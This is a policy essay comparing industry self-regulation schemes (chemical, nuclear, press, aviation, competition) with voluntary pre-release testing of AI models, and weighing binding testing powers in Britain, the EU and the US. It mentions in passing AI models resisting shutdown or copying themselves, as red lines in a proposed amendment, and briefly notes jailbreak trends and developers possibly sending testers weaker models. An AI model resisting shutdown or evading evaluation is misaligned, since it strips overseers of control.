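In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted the chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless firms hurt the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

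King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the chemical trade association's Responsible Care programme demanded of its members. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

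The programme might still have worked. Members met often, so good companies could teach weaker ones and embarrass those that lagged. But a heavy polluter might also have joined for the good reputation and then done nothing.

To find out which had happened, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each factory was above or below that figure.

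The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than is typical of their line of business. They also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same firm over time, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, though more confident that it had not helped.

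Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members began improving faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same ten years, so the total alone could have made the programme look like a great success. Figures on AI safeguards could be misread in the same way. AISI reported that universal jailbreaks were taking longer to find, but nobody has compared developers that work closely with the institutes with similar developers that don't.

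#### Whether membership made pollution worse

Companies chose whether to join the programme, which weakens King and Lenox's comparison. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

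Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant then joins as well, although nothing has changed there. Plants like the one in Louisiana therefore give a fairer picture of what membership does.

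On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's size, found no improvement from membership and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis.

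The method also assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it cut pollution in Louisiana. If it did, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the programme would look better than it was. That error would therefore be unlikely to explain why membership seemed to make pollution worse.

King and Lenox had suggested a possible explanation, which is that membership works like insurance. A company that belongs to a respected programme looks careful, so its critics turn their attention elsewhere and the company can relax. An AI developer could use a testing partnership in the same way if journalists and customers took "tested by the government" to mean that the government had found the model safe.

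#### Where the programme did better

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

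If that is right, developers should be quick to fix flaws that threaten their own business, as OpenAI was with the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Voluntary testing would be less reliable for dangers that mainly affect people outside the company, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, especially if the remedy is a long delay.

The programme made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Both pollution studies end before then, so they are evidence about promises that nobody outside the company checked.

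King and Lenox thought that an industry programme might need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". The institutes that test consenting AI developers are informed outsiders, but they can only check developers, not sanction them. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King later treated discipline and checking as separate requirements. Effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

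The small number of frontier developers might also help a voluntary programme work. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a large member of a small group may do more than its share because it has so much to lose if the group fails. They thought this might apply to Du Pont, and it could equally apply to an AI company whose value depends on public trust in AI.

Other differences make the comparison less encouraging. Chemical companies had to obey pollution laws whether or not they joined, so Responsible Care only had to add to existing rules. Researchers could discover that it was failing only because one of those laws made every factory report its emissions. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No law produces comparable figures for unreleased AI models, so a testing programme could fail in the same way for years without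 anyone being able to show it.

### Self-audits under inspection and under threat

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered to reduce or waive penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. But a company can easily promise to audit itself and then do very little. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when such promises lead to real improvement. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to compare how well they followed through under different kinds of enforcement.

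Organisations were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely to when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions.

These findings seem to conflict because a company that expects inspections presumably also fears what the inspectors might do, but inspections and explicit threats affect companies at different times. Inspections continue after a company promises to audit itself, so a plant manager knows that somebody will notice if the audits are a sham, and that competitors, who will also be inspected, cannot save money by skipping theirs. An explicit threat mainly affects a company before it makes the promise, and a manager who signs up to remove the threat may have achieved that as soon as they sign.

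Short and Toffel argue that some kinds of enforcement support an organisation's sense that it ought to comply, while others undermine it. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's view that a sanction should stay in the background.

The companies that received threats may also have been less willing to begin with. Suppose 100 companies volunteer without pressure and 80 keep their promise. The agency then threatens another 100 into joining, and 40 keep theirs. The threatened companies keep their promises half as often, but the total number of companies that do so has risen from 80 to 120. A lower rate of follow-through therefore does not prove that the threat was a mistake, although an agency that judged its success by the 200 promises made would badly overestimate it.

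Companies with a poor record of compliance were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary deterrence.

Every facility in the study was subject to a binding law with penalties, so the study does not support having no sanctions. The companies that did best had not received an explicit threat, but they knew that the EPA could punish them. A developer dealing with AISI has no such knowledge.

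The result is more useful as a guide to recruiting reluctant developers. In 2026 the American administration pressed Meta to submit its models for review. If AI companies behave like these factories, a company that signs under such pressure will need closer checking than one that volunteered. The testing body would check when the company submits its next few models and whether they match the versions it sells.

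### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams, which include experienced people from other companies, to watch how each plant's staff work, and then grades the plant. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them.

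The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a company or close a plant, but it has told chief executives how their plants compare with one another, which embarrasses those with poor results in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had by 2000 twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO may have made only two referrals in about 20 years because companies took the possibility seriously enough to improve first, or because it was reluctant to report the companies that paid for it.

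Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but it is hard to tell how much the voluntary part contributed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become safer anyway.

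INPO is nevertheless a closer match for frontier AI than Responsible Care. It deals with relatively few companies, its inspectors understand the technology, and one disaster could damage the whole industry. An AI institute could copy some of its methods without any new law. For instance, it could privately show each developer's chief executive how the company's safeguards compared with its competitors'.

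Competition is the main obstacle. Most American power companies had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, and state officials set their prices, so one company lost nothing by teaching another to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a company that spends an extra month on safety may lose both.

AISI also has no enforcement agency to turn to when persuasion fails. INPO's inspectors could report an operator that refused to improve its plant to an agency with the power to shut the plant down, whereas if a developer refused to fix a model, AISI could tell a minister, who has no power to stop the release either.

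### A press watchdog that publishers could leave

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, after an official inquiry warned that the alternative was regulation by law. The commission judged complaints against a code that editors had written. It could require a newspaper to print a critical ruling but could not fine it. Publishers funded the commission and supplied much of what it knew about them.

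In 2009 Britain's Press Complaints Commission looked into new reports that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked many people's phones. The commission had no power to search files or make anyone testify, so it mostly asked questions and accepted the answers. It said it had found no evidence that the newspaper had materially misled it. Two years later the scale of the hacking became clear, the newspaper closed, and the commission withdrew its report.

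Publishers could also leave the system. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which owned the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*, stopped paying its contribution and left. In response, the commission stopped handling complaints about the company's titles, which mainly hurt readers who had complaints.

A threat of legislation had helped to create the UK's Press Complaints Commission, but governments did not carry it out. In 1993 Sir David Calcutt, who had led the original inquiry, reported that the commission was not effective and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government declined. After the phone-hacking scandal, Parliament passed a measure in 2013 that could have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs, even when the publishers won. Ministers never brought it into force and Parliament repealed it in 2024, so publishers who had doubted the threats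 were right again.

The commission's successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, opened in 2014. It binds its members by contract and can fine them up to £1 million. Joining is still voluntary, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* chose not to join. A contract can therefore make it harder for members to leave, but it does not bind companies that never sign.

AI testing has the same weakness, and a single departure would matter more than it did for newspapers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one leaving could remove the world's most capable model from testing.

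The hacking episode applies less well to AISI, which runs its own experiments on a model and does not have to accept a developer's word about what the model can do. A developer could still mislead it by sending a weaker version or leaving out facts about training, but this takes more effort than denying an accusation in a letter. AISI is also part of the government and, unlike the commission, does not depend on industry for its budget.

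### Why pilots report their mistakes

People who favour a cooperative approach often point to aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. The American scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, but the warning did not reach TWA.

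The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received around two million reports.

The procedure is simple.

1. A pilot who has, for example, flown into restricted airspace by mistake sends NASA a report.
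2. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for more detail. They then remove the information that could identify anyone and return a dated slip to the pilot.
3. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database and warns the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still put it on record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the slip shows that the pilot reported within ten days.

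The FAA does not extend this protection to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to pilots with a recent record of violations.

The waiver has value because the FAA can punish pilots, even though NASA cannot. Suppose reporting a mistake is a burden of 1 to a pilot, in time and worry, a suspension would be a burden of 100, and the FAA has a 5 percent chance of finding out about the mistake. Reporting then spares the pilot an expected burden of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 1, so even a selfish pilot should report. If the FAA could not suspend anyone, the waiver would be worthless, and NASA would receive reports only from pilots who wanted to make flying safer.

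Many pilots want to report hazards, and some reports describe hazards for which the reporter was not to blame and could not have expected a penalty. Nobody knows how many of the two million reports NASA would have received without the FAA's waiver of penalties, so it is unclear how much of the reporting scheme's success depends on the FAA.

This history supports having AI developers report problems to a different body from the one that penalises them. Pilots were uneasy with the original arrangement because the same agency received reports and imposed penalties. AISI or CAISI could take NASA's role, but there is currently no equivalent of the FAA whose penalties a developer could avoid by reporting a problem to the testers.

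Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a confusing runway sign could have come from almost any of them. But there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of a model's failure would often identify the company. The scheme might suit individual employees better. An engineer could report that colleagues had ignored a test result, and the institute could ask the company about it without revealing which of its many engineers had made the report.

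Even a generous waiver would not cover the most worrying conduct, such as sending the testers a weaker model on purpose. The aviation scheme protects honest mistakes, such as a pilot's wrong turn, but not deliberate violations. An honest mistake in setting up a test would be comparable to the wrong turn.

### Direct tests of responsive regulation

None of these programmes was designed to follow Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to respond to each firm according to its conduct. The most direct test of whether this advice works comes from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the law against price-fixing and misleading customers.

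Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, used newspapers and television to publicise its cases. He thought businesses should be a little afraid of the regulator. Many business leaders called the publicity "trial by media" and said it would destroy their willingness to cooperate. Shortly after Fels retired, the legal scholar Christine Parker and the political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed large Australian businesses, and 999 of them replied.

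#### What the survey confirmed

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested two versions of the theory using firms' accounts of how they and the regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation. One version was based on tit-for-tat and the other on restorative justice, which relies on discussing how to repair the harm.

| Version of responsive regulation | Effect on firms' behaviour | Effect on firms' attitudes |
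|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A small amount of evidence | Not confirmed |
| Restorative justice | Not confirmed | Clearer evidence |

Nielsen and Parker also found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. This may be the most awkward result for the theory, because a regulator can hardly benefit from escalating and forgiving if firms do not notice it doing either.

Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that the pyramid is supposed to make compliance the sensible choice for a calculating firm and to make later punishment seem fair. The survey gave some support to each half of the theory, but it did not find a single approach that improved both firms' behaviour and their attitudes.

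A second article from the survey, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* (2011), was more encouraging. It divided the businesses by whether they saw the ACCC as threatening, unthreatening, or both strong and fair. Seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as strong and fair tended to manage compliance better and have better attitudes towards the law. Only a minority of firms saw it that way, and Parker and Nielsen thought that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

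Both articles rely on what businesses reported about themselves. The ACCC may have treated companies better because they already took the law seriously, or such companies may have been more inclined to think it fair. Their compliance may therefore have preceded their favourable view of the ACCC rather than resulted from it.

An AI institute might find it easier to be responsive than the ACCC did. Most businesses rarely deal with a competition regulator, so they have little chance to notice patterns in its behaviour. OpenAI's staff met AISI's about once a week during their 2025 collaboration, and would soon notice if the institute became stricter or more relaxed. But the ACCC could take any of the 999 businesses surveyed to court. The survey can help show how a regulator with penalties should behave, but it included no firms whose regulator lacked them.

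#### Later studies

*The Tone from Above* (Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment that comes closer to testing friendliness by itself. The Dutch Authority for Financial Markets depends on firms for information that only they have. The experiment tested whether firms reported more accurately and fully after the authority told them that its strategy was supportive. On average, the message made no difference. Its effect varied with how far ahead a firm was looking, as the theory of repeated games would suggest, but not with the firm's size.

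This study is the most relevant to disclosure by AI developers. It suggests that an institute gains little by announcing that it is industry's partner, as the American centre did in 2025. It is weaker evidence against the British approach, because AISI has offered developers months of skilled work as well as a friendly message.

Firms may also miss the friendly intent of a regulator's message. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed and interviewed food inspectors and conducted a survey. Inspectors used different styles in similar cases, and businesses tended to find them more coercive than they meant to be. A testing institute that cannot impose penalties may have less of this problem, but it could still arise when a request comes from the White House, which can punish a developer.

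The wider evidence on responsive regulation is mixed. *Responsive regulation (4)*, a 2020 review by Regulatory Frontlines, found 30 articles that directly assessed the approach, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result was mixed or unclear, or there was no difference. The successes included higher sales tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of the favourable results came without figures. Many of the studies also took place within five years of a reform, which may have been too early to see its full effect.

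According to the review, responsive regulation is likely to work better when regulators and firms meet repeatedly, and when firms think long term and believe that the regulator will carry out its threats. A reputation for softness is likely to weaken compliance across an industry. An early penalty sometimes helps by showing firms that the regulator is serious. AI testing often involves repeated meetings, but an institute with no penalties cannot make its threats credible without outside help.

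Drawing on British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, argue that voluntary or industry-led schemes for AI are no substitute for public regulators with meaningful powers of enforcement. The law already imposes duties in all three areas, so these cases are better evidence of what powerful regulators can do than of how a purely voluntary scheme would have performed. They also found that giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise its work on safety without much public benefit. The same problem could arise at CAISI, which also has to defend American companies abroad.

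The review also cites Bridget Hutter's research on British railways, which found that companies could have all the safety procedures the law required without applying them, or without staff who understood them. The review concludes that monitoring does more than the threat of punishment to keep companies alert in such cases. An AI institute could usefully monitor companies this way without the power to fine them, but only if they let it in.

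## Whether binding powers would strengthen or damage cooperation

On 6 December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed making it a legal duty for developers to allow independent testing before release, arguing that Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had listed the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Whether Reynolds or the committee is right depends partly on which powers a law would create.

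### Four different powers

Different binding powers would let a public body order a developer to hand over a model for testing, demand documents such as the results of the developer's own tests, fine the developer for refusing or lying, or keep a model off the market until the developer had fixed a problem.

Testers would need rights to both access and information, because access alone could leave them with no explanation of the model, and information alone would leave them relying on the developer's account. A developer could respect both rights and still release a model after being told that its safeguards had failed. Only the power to stop a release deals directly with that case. Penalties help enforce the other powers, but they can apply only where the developer has a legal duty.

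| Power | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require access | None for frontier models | Yes | None for the testing centre |
| Require information | None specific to frontier models | Yes | Consumer investigations and some state law |
| Penalise refusal of testing | None | Yes | None |
| Stop a release | No general power | Yes | Possible under national security law |

The powers also differ in how much they burden a developer. Answering a request for documents takes staff time, while a company could lose its lead over a rival if its release is stopped. A developer might accept a duty to provide access and still strongly oppose a power to stop its launch.

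### Whether companies would retreat to the legal minimum

When a developer voluntarily gives testers access to a model, its engineers and the testers can decide together what would be useful. Once the law requires access, the developer's lawyers will want to know exactly what the company must provide. They may advise against offering anything more, in case a regulator later uses it as evidence. Constantin reports that British officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

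Suppose an institute scores each developer's cooperation from 0 to 10. Four developers score 8 and a fifth refuses all testing, for a total of 32. A new law then requires a score of at least 5, and the fifth developer complies. If the other four all drop to 5, the total falls to 25. If only one of them does, the total rises to 34, because the fifth developer's gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 3.

But the total may be the wrong measure. The lowest score rises from 0 to 5 whatever the willing developers do. That is a large gain if the main danger is a model nobody has tested, but a poor exchange if testers can find the worst flaws only with an engineer's enthusiastic help.

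It is unclear how many developers would cooperate less if the institute had binding powers. The factories Short and Toffel studied kept their promises less often after explicit threats but more often under heavy inspection, and the coal mine safety directors confided in inspectors who could prosecute. Developers would still want the institute's expertise and the credibility that testing brings. The most likely loss is candour about weaknesses the testers have not yet found, but a statutory promise not to punish voluntary disclosures could limit that loss.

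Parliament could also make compulsory access a fallback. A developer whose agreement with AISI was working would be exempt from the statutory procedure, but would lose the exemption if it repeatedly sent models late. In the example, the four willing developers could stay at 8 while the fifth rose to 5, for a total of 37. The exemption would give AISI a benefit to withdraw, which Scholz's model requires and AISI now largely lacks. AISI would also come under pressure to renew the exemptions of powerful companies, so someone else should probably decide on renewals.

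### Whether a law would protect willing developers

A developer that waits for testers can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose a developer that waits four weeks loses 6 units if its rival launches in the meantime, but only 1 if both wait, and gains 2 from the testers' findings. It ends up 4 units worse off if it waits alone and 1 better off if both wait. The developer could therefore sensibly refuse to wait voluntarily and still support a law that made both companies wait.

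This may help explain why Anthropic's chief executive asked governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". A large company can also have a self-interested reason to welcome regulation, because compliance takes a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. A £5 million compliance bill is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion, but 5 percent for a competitor with sales of £100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by applying the duty only to the most capable models and paying for the government's testers from taxes.

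The protection is limited because a British law could make every company wait before selling in Britain but could not stop a competitor from launching first in California or Shenzhen. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The case for compelling access is therefore stronger than the case for compelling candour. Legislators can define access fairly precisely, and one developer's refusal can put every other developer at a disadvantage. Candour is much harder to define, and a badly designed law could easily reduce it.

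### What the Commons committee found missing

The committee published its report on 18 November 2026. It warned that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access to models nor disclosure of incidents, and it identified gaps in ten areas:

1. definitions of harm and acceptable risk
2. statutory powers for access to models
3. independent verification of safety claims
4. controls on training, containment and internal use
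5. evidence of safety before release
6. compulsory reporting of incidents
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. liability and redress
10. protection for whistleblowers

Several of these gaps depend on one another. A regulator with the power to halt a release but no definition of acceptable risk would have to argue about the standard just before the launch. A right of access that began only when a company planned a release would not cover models the company kept for its own use. Protection for whistleblowers would help a regulator enforce access, because an engineer could reveal that the company had sent testers a weaker version of the model.

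The committee did not think any single law would be enough, and suggested that Britain might need targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would make developers decide which precautions were adequate and answer for that judgement later. This gives them useful flexibility, but the duty needs to be accompanied by a power to intervene beforehand when the harm could be catastrophic.

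Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a related conclusion in September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI but no single body coordinated the regulators. The committee also objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations that used their models. For example, a hospital that buys a model can stop using it, but only the developer can retrain it, so regulating the hospital alone would leave the problem with the organisation less able to fix it.

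Ministers have been inconsistent about legislation. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No law let Narayan enforce that instruction. By December Reynolds was arguing against a legal duty to test. The government had by then been promising and delaying an AI bill for more than two years.

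### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While ministers put off a dedicated AI bill, they began adding AI provisions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer systems behind essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill's protections against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. The ideas included reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

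The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. The government would consult industry and set detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

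Critics saw a much larger power in the Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and apply sanctions if they refused. On this reading, if an energy company used a model, the Bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

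The two accounts are compatible if the government drafted a broad power that it intended to use narrowly. A minister who wants to investigate an attack on a power station may need to inspect the model involved, and a clause that allows this could also allow inspections in other circumstances. The later regulations would then set the power's limits. In that case, Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, because Parliament would be approving the power before seeing most of them.

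Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would not create a general right to test models before release. The route Smith describes starts with an essential service that uses the model, but an unreleased model may have no users outside the company. The route might also exclude developers that sell only to consumers. The amendment could therefore give a regulator useful powers after an incident without giving AISI the access it wants several weeks before a launch.

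Peers were due to consider the amendment on 26 October, which Smith thought would be the only real opportunity to examine it. Because the government plans further regulations, passing the clause would not immediately create a working inspection system. The Commons committee's report, published three weeks after 26 October, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap.

#### Directions to a developer's customers

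At an earlier stage of the same Bill, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government proposed amendments on "vendor-related directions", a power that acts on a developer's customers. A minister could order an operator of essential services to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if its use could create a risk to national security. The power would apply whether or not the supplier was based in Britain.

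The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, and would normally consult the operator and the supplier. Parliament would usually have to approve the list of operators that could receive such orders. The minister could keep an order secret if national security required it. Britain already has a similar power for telecommunications, which it used in 2022 to make operators remove equipment by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks.

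If an AI developer refused testing, ministers might use this power to keep its model out of hospitals or power stations. But they would need to show that using the model could endanger national security, and a refusal alone might not be enough. The developer could also keep selling to everybody else.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more drastic power in the Commons. His amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, defined an emergency as a case in which an AI system used by a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks. The parliamentary record from June 2026 shows no decision on the amendment. The power could help contain a model already causing damage, but a developer's refusal to share a model would not trigger it.

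### Binding powers behind a voluntary code in Europe

The European Union has gone further than Britain. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

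A voluntary code of practice forms the base of the European system. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law, while those that don't must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, but it had no duty to the American testing centre after refusing to sign an agreement with the centre.

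If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can talk to the developer, demand information and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

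When a developer offers a commitment during discussions, such as stronger safeguards against biological misuse, the Act also lets the Commission make it binding and take no further action as long as the developer keeps it. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since the state enforces a rule that the developer wrote.

Europe's system is weaker on timing than Britain's, where the government often gets access to models earlier despite having almost none of the EU's legal powers. Developers that sign the code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks at around the time they put the model on the market. The Office can demand access to check compliance or investigate a risk, but the Act does not provide for routine government testing in the weeks before every launch. A developer could probably comply with European law without any government having tested its model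 beforehand.

Europe's enforcement powers were four months old in December 2026, too new to show whether they make developers less candid. The European system does show that a government can keep cooperation at the base of the pyramid and still have penalties.

### Reporting rules and protection from liability in the United States

In October 2026, the White House demanded incident reports without a legal structure like Europe's. It stated no penalty for not reporting, so a company has to guess what will happen if it leaves an incident out.

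A California law signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. The law does not give any government institute the right to test a model before release.

In November 2026 Washington moved to limit liability for companies that report incidents. Such protection can encourage reporting, much as American pilots report mistakes partly to avoid suspension. But its value depends on what a company would risk by staying silent.

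Suppose an incident would cost a developer 50 in lawsuits if it became public, and it has a 30 percent chance of becoming public if the developer says nothing. Silence has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, while reporting without protection costs the full 50. If a new law halves the liability of companies that report, reporting still costs 25, which is more than 15, so a selfish company keeps quiet.

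If the government relied on protection alone, it would have to remove over 70 percent of the liability to make reporting cheaper than silence. It could instead add a penalty for hiding an incident. With liability cut by half, a penalty of 34 is just enough, because silence then costs 0.3 × (50 + 34) = 25.2, while reporting costs 25. Protection and punishment therefore work better together. A penalty also lets the government leave more liability in place, which matters to people harmed by the incident who may want compensation.

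The American government has shown that it can stop a release without its testing centre having powers of its own. When it acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, officials used existing legislation, according to one peer in a House of Lords debate. However, developers may have little idea of which conduct will lead the government to use an existing national security power, and so little guidance on how to avoid it.

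### Separating the tester from the enforcer

If Britain created binding powers, it would have to decide who should hold them. AISI already has the necessary expertise, so giving it enforcement powers would avoid the cost of setting up another body. AISI could also act immediately on what it found.

Baroness Kidron and two other peers proposed an amendment to the cybersecurity Bill that would require AISI to assess and approve certain AI products before anyone could supply them in Britain. Companies would have to show that a product could not cross several "red lines", such as resisting shutdown, copying itself dangerously or helping to develop biological weapons. Lord Clement-Jones, one of Kidron's co-sponsors, also proposed an amendment that refers to a separate clause on AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

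Kidron's clause would set a very demanding test. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it. AISI would have to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable, and it would share the blame if it approved a product that later caused a disaster. Testers who had approved a model might also be slower to publicise its flaws. AISI has little more than 100 technical specialists, and it could no longer choose to study a few models deeply, because every company covered by the clause would be waiting for its approval.

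AISI could remain an adviser if a different regulator ordered reluctant developers to provide access and imposed any fines. Britain already has a loose example of this arrangement. A minister told a parliamentary committee that AISI often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help it use its powers in light of what AISI knows about the models.

Developers would still worry about what the testers told the regulator. A statute could require AISI to report when it had asked for a model, when it had received one and whether the version matched the released product. The statute could also keep technical findings confidential unless the testers believed the model posed a serious danger and the developer would not act. The exception is necessary because a regulator that never heard about dangerous findings could not stop a release.

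The American experience shows that formally separating testers from enforcers may not be enough. The testing centre cannot punish developers, but the White House has considerable influence over their contracts and products, and it reportedly asked the centre's staff for informal reports. A developer that expected its private disclosures to reach the White House might treat the testers as enforcers whatever their legal status. A British law would therefore need to name a separate regulator and also restrict what ministers could ask testers to reveal.

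Separation also takes time and money. The regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand AISI's evidence and defend its decision in court. If it had to repeat every test, it might not finish before the launch. It could avoid most of this work in cases about access, since showing that a developer failed to deliver a model requires no expertise in chemistry or programming.

### What a smaller market can demand

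Reynolds's main objection was that developers could avoid Britain. There is some evidence that they already delay products there. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States.

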